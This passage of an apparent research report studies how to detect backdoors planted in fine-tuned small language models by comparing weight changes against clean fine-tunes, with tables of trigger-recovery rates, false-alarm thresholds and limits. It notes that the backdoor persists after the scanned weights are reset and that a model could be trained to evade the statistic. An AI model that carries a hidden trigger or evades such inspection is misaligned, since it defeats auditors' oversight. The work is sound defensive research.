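The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlate at 0.78, so one set accounts for about 61% of the variance in the other. Khilar tested both raw and standardised scores on three trigger phrases, and the standardised score recovered all three while the raw score recovered none.

Three cases are few, and an earlier version of the method gives a more mixed picture. It used the token's embedding as the input at every layer and read the MLP matrices:

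| Base model | Trigger found by raw score | Trigger found by standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 11 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

So the raw score can work for some base models, but an inspector cannot tell beforehand which ones.

Khilar then fixed the procedure and ran it on 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The top-ranked candidate was an exact trigger token every time. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. The method also succeeded on six Qwen2.5-0.5B models, which Khilar leaves out of the count because clean models on that base answered only 57% of the questions correctly.

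The 14 models use only six trigger phrases, each trained with two or three seeds. If the phrases are the independent cases, six successes out of six are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%. Khilar had also already used the two GPT-2 phrases in experiments that determined which layers to read. The method considers only alphabetic candidates of at least three letters, so it could not identify a trigger made of digits.

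### Rescaling deltas of different sizes

Khilar also uses these scores to test whether a model has a backdoor at all. The test compares the suspect's highest z-score over all tokens and sites with a threshold, the highest value from clean models not used in the standardisation. At first this threshold flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and they scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold.

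A smaller change looks more suspicious, probably because a clean fine-tune is subtracted from it. Suppose two clean deltas turn a token's input into outputs of length 1 that point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9. Their difference has length 0.45. If one delta is a quarter of the size, less of the shared part cancels, and the difference has length 0.78.

The correction multiplies each model's delta from the base by a constant, separately at each site, so that its Frobenius norm equals the median norm of the clean models there:

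rescaled ΔW = ΔW × (median clean norm) / ‖ΔW‖_F.

The clean reference is subtracted afterwards. With this change, the threshold flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. The score of one model trained at twice the usual rate fell from 23 times the threshold to 11 times.

Rescaling discards the overall size of the delta, which the section on norms showed to be a weak signal. It does not correct for differences in which layers changed most or how concentrated the change is.

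### Allowing for a search over many sites

A backdoor may leave a trace only in one layer's attention matrices, so Khilar gives each token its highest z-score over ten sites, the attention and MLP matrices of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Taking the maximum also raises the scores of clean models. If clean scores exceed a threshold 5% of the time at one site, they would exceed it at one or more of the ten sites about 40% of the time if the sites were independent, and 5% of the time if all ten scores always moved together.

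The Bonferroni correction from the section on rows covers the worst case by requiring 0.5% at each site. The Westfall–Young procedure instead repeats the whole search on clean data. The inspector computes every site's z-score for each pair of clean models, takes the maximum for each pair, and compares the suspect's maximum with these maxima. The comparison therefore accounts for any dependence between sites, which *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) gives as the main reason the procedure is less conservative than Bonferroni. The procedure works equally well for the largest z-score among thousands of rows or the largest singular value among all matrices.

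Repeating the search corrects the false-alarm rate, but the maximum can still be a poor detector because clean models score much higher at some sites than at others. Across the sites that Khilar examined, the clean maxima ranged from 0.9 to 14.7, so a noisy site can score higher than one that contains the trace. When Khilar tried to correct for this by dividing each site's scores by its clean maximum, recovery on ordinary SmolLM2 backdoors fell from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8.

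The noisy sites were also the informative ones. In the MLP matrices, the clean maximum averaged 9.3 in layers 0 to 8 and 3.3 in layers 10 to 20, presumably because fine-tuning acts most on the early layers, whether the model is learning capital cities or a trigger. The clean maximum was also an unreliable divisor, since the maxima from two clean models differed by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0 at the same site.

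### How many clean models are needed

Khilar uses five clean models plus a separate one as the reference, and describes this as the smallest workable set. The set is large enough to rank tokens within one suspect model, but too small to estimate a false-alarm rate precisely.

Without assumptions about the distribution, an inspector can only rank the suspect among the clean models. If n clean models and a clean suspect come from the same source, the suspect ranks highest with probability 1/(n + 1). *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) states the general limit, which is that a p-value of this kind can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1), however extreme the suspect. Assuming that the clean values are Gaussian allows stronger statements, but the inspector must then allow for having estimated the mean and standard deviation from few models:

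| Clean models | Smallest p-value from ranking | z needed for 1% false alarms, if Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 9% | 3.0 |
| 20 | 5% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.4 |

With five clean models, a z-score of 3 has a p-value of 2.6%, compared with the 0.13% in the section on rows.

The problem is much worse in a search over a whole vocabulary. For 49,152 tokens, the corrected threshold in the section on rows was 4.8. It would be about 45 with a standard deviation estimated from five models, and about 11 with ten, because the spread of some tokens will be badly underestimated. Forming ten pairs from five models does not avoid this, because pairs that share a model are not independent. Token z-scores from a handful of clean models are therefore useful for ranking candidates but should not be looked up in a Gaussian table.

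Adding clean models helps only if the threshold is chosen well. A threshold set at the highest clean value can only rise as models are added, and each rise makes the detector less sensitive. A threshold set at a fixed percentile of the clean values stabilizes instead.

### Clean models trained differently from the suspect

The inspector rarely knows the suspect's training recipe. Rescaling handles a different learning rate, and earlier sections showed that number format, LoRA rank and matrix type have to match. The training data are harder to match. Altaf measured how far the 16 strongest output directions of two deltas overlap, on a scale where 1 means identical subspaces:

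| Two fine-tunes of one base | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data, different seed and sample | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
| Different data (instructions, Wikipedia, code) | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Random subspaces | 0.02–0.04 | 0.02–0.04 |

On SmolLM2, the update of an ordinary code fine-tune would overlap with those of clean instruction fine-tunes about a third as much as theirs overlap with one another, so a test for unfamiliar directions would wrongly flag it. Released models vary even more. *GRRR* (2026) compared eight pairs of independently post-trained models, each pair from one base, and found that the cosine between the two updates in a pair ranged from 0.003 to 0.146.

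Khilar's token scores were less sensitive to the training data. The method recovered a trigger token for all six trigger phrases, whether the clean models had learned the same task as the suspect or an unrelated one. This is encouraging, but all the suspect models had learned the same task, capital cities.

For other statistics, a set of clean models is safer if the models vary in whatever the inspector doesn't know about the suspect. This widens the spread of clean values and hides weaker backdoors, but a false-alarm rate estimated from models trained with one recipe holds only for models made with that recipe.

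What counts as unusual also depends on the clean models used for comparison. In one of Khilar's controls, the trigger word ranked 107th in a model trained on the trigger phrase with correct answers, but 18,686th in a clean model never trained on the phrase. In the controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues, described in the previous section, some triggers ranked nearly as high as they did in the backdoored models. A model fine-tuned on a company's product names could therefore stand out from clean models that were never trained on them. The TrojAI programme allows for this by including clean models whose training data contain the trigger without any change in the answer.

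### When there are no clean fine-tunes

The inspector can often train or download ordinary fine-tunes of the same base for comparison. Training a few LoRA adapters on public data takes little compute for a small base, and popular bases have many published derivatives. Published derivatives may have been tampered with, and some are copies or continuations of one another, so there are fewer independent models than there appear to be. Using medians across the comparison models limits the effect of tampering if only a minority are affected.

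When no clean fine-tune is available, the simplest fallback is to subtract only the base and rank the raw scores. Khilar tried this for one trigger phrase on SmolLM2-360M, and the trigger word ranked 1, 3 and 5 in three models, compared with 1, 2 and 1 when subtracting a clean fine-tune. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same method ranked the trigger between 370 and 666. Removing the strongest singular directions, in the hope that they represent ordinary training, worsened the ranks. With five removed, the ranks on SmolLM2 were about 34,000, 3,400 and 22.

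Three other references are available for any model:

- A random matrix of the same shape and norm gives an exact baseline for every metric. It is too easy to beat, since every ordinary release that Altaf measured was more concentrated than noise.
- The pretrained weights are a harder reference because they already have structure. But they result from a different process, and ordinary updates are usually more concentrated than they are, as the section on norms showed. In the last MLP matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B the instruction update and the weights were level, so the size of the difference also depends on the matrix.
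- Other layers of the same delta share the suspect's data, learning rate and number format. A matrix can be compared with the same type of matrix in neighbouring layers, which exposes an edit confined to one layer. This works poorly when a backdoor affects many layers alike, or when ordinary training is itself uneven, as the sixteenfold range of clean maxima shows.

In Tanveer's results, an edit changed only three MLP matrices, whereas the benign and poisoned fine-tunes each changed 196. Even without clean models, counting the changed matrices identified the edit, but it could not separate the two fine-tunes.

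### How far the evidence reaches

Khilar tested the standardised score only on models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters. All learned one synthetic task and one planted behaviour, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training prompts and the embedding table frozen. An attacker with a larger training set might put the trigger in a far smaller share of prompts. It is unclear how the score compares with methods that run the suspect model, because Khilar did not test any of them on these models. Someone who knows the statistic can also train a model to evade it.

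The score detects a trace that accompanies the backdoor but does not locate its cause. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its base value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Disabling it required resetting the first 7, 9 and 15 layers of three models, respectively, so the behaviour is spread redundantly over more weights than the scan covers. Conversely, a Qwen model that had lost its backdoor during further training on clean data still had a trigger token at rank one. Candidates from this score therefore need the same test on ordinary prompts as the candidates in the previous section.
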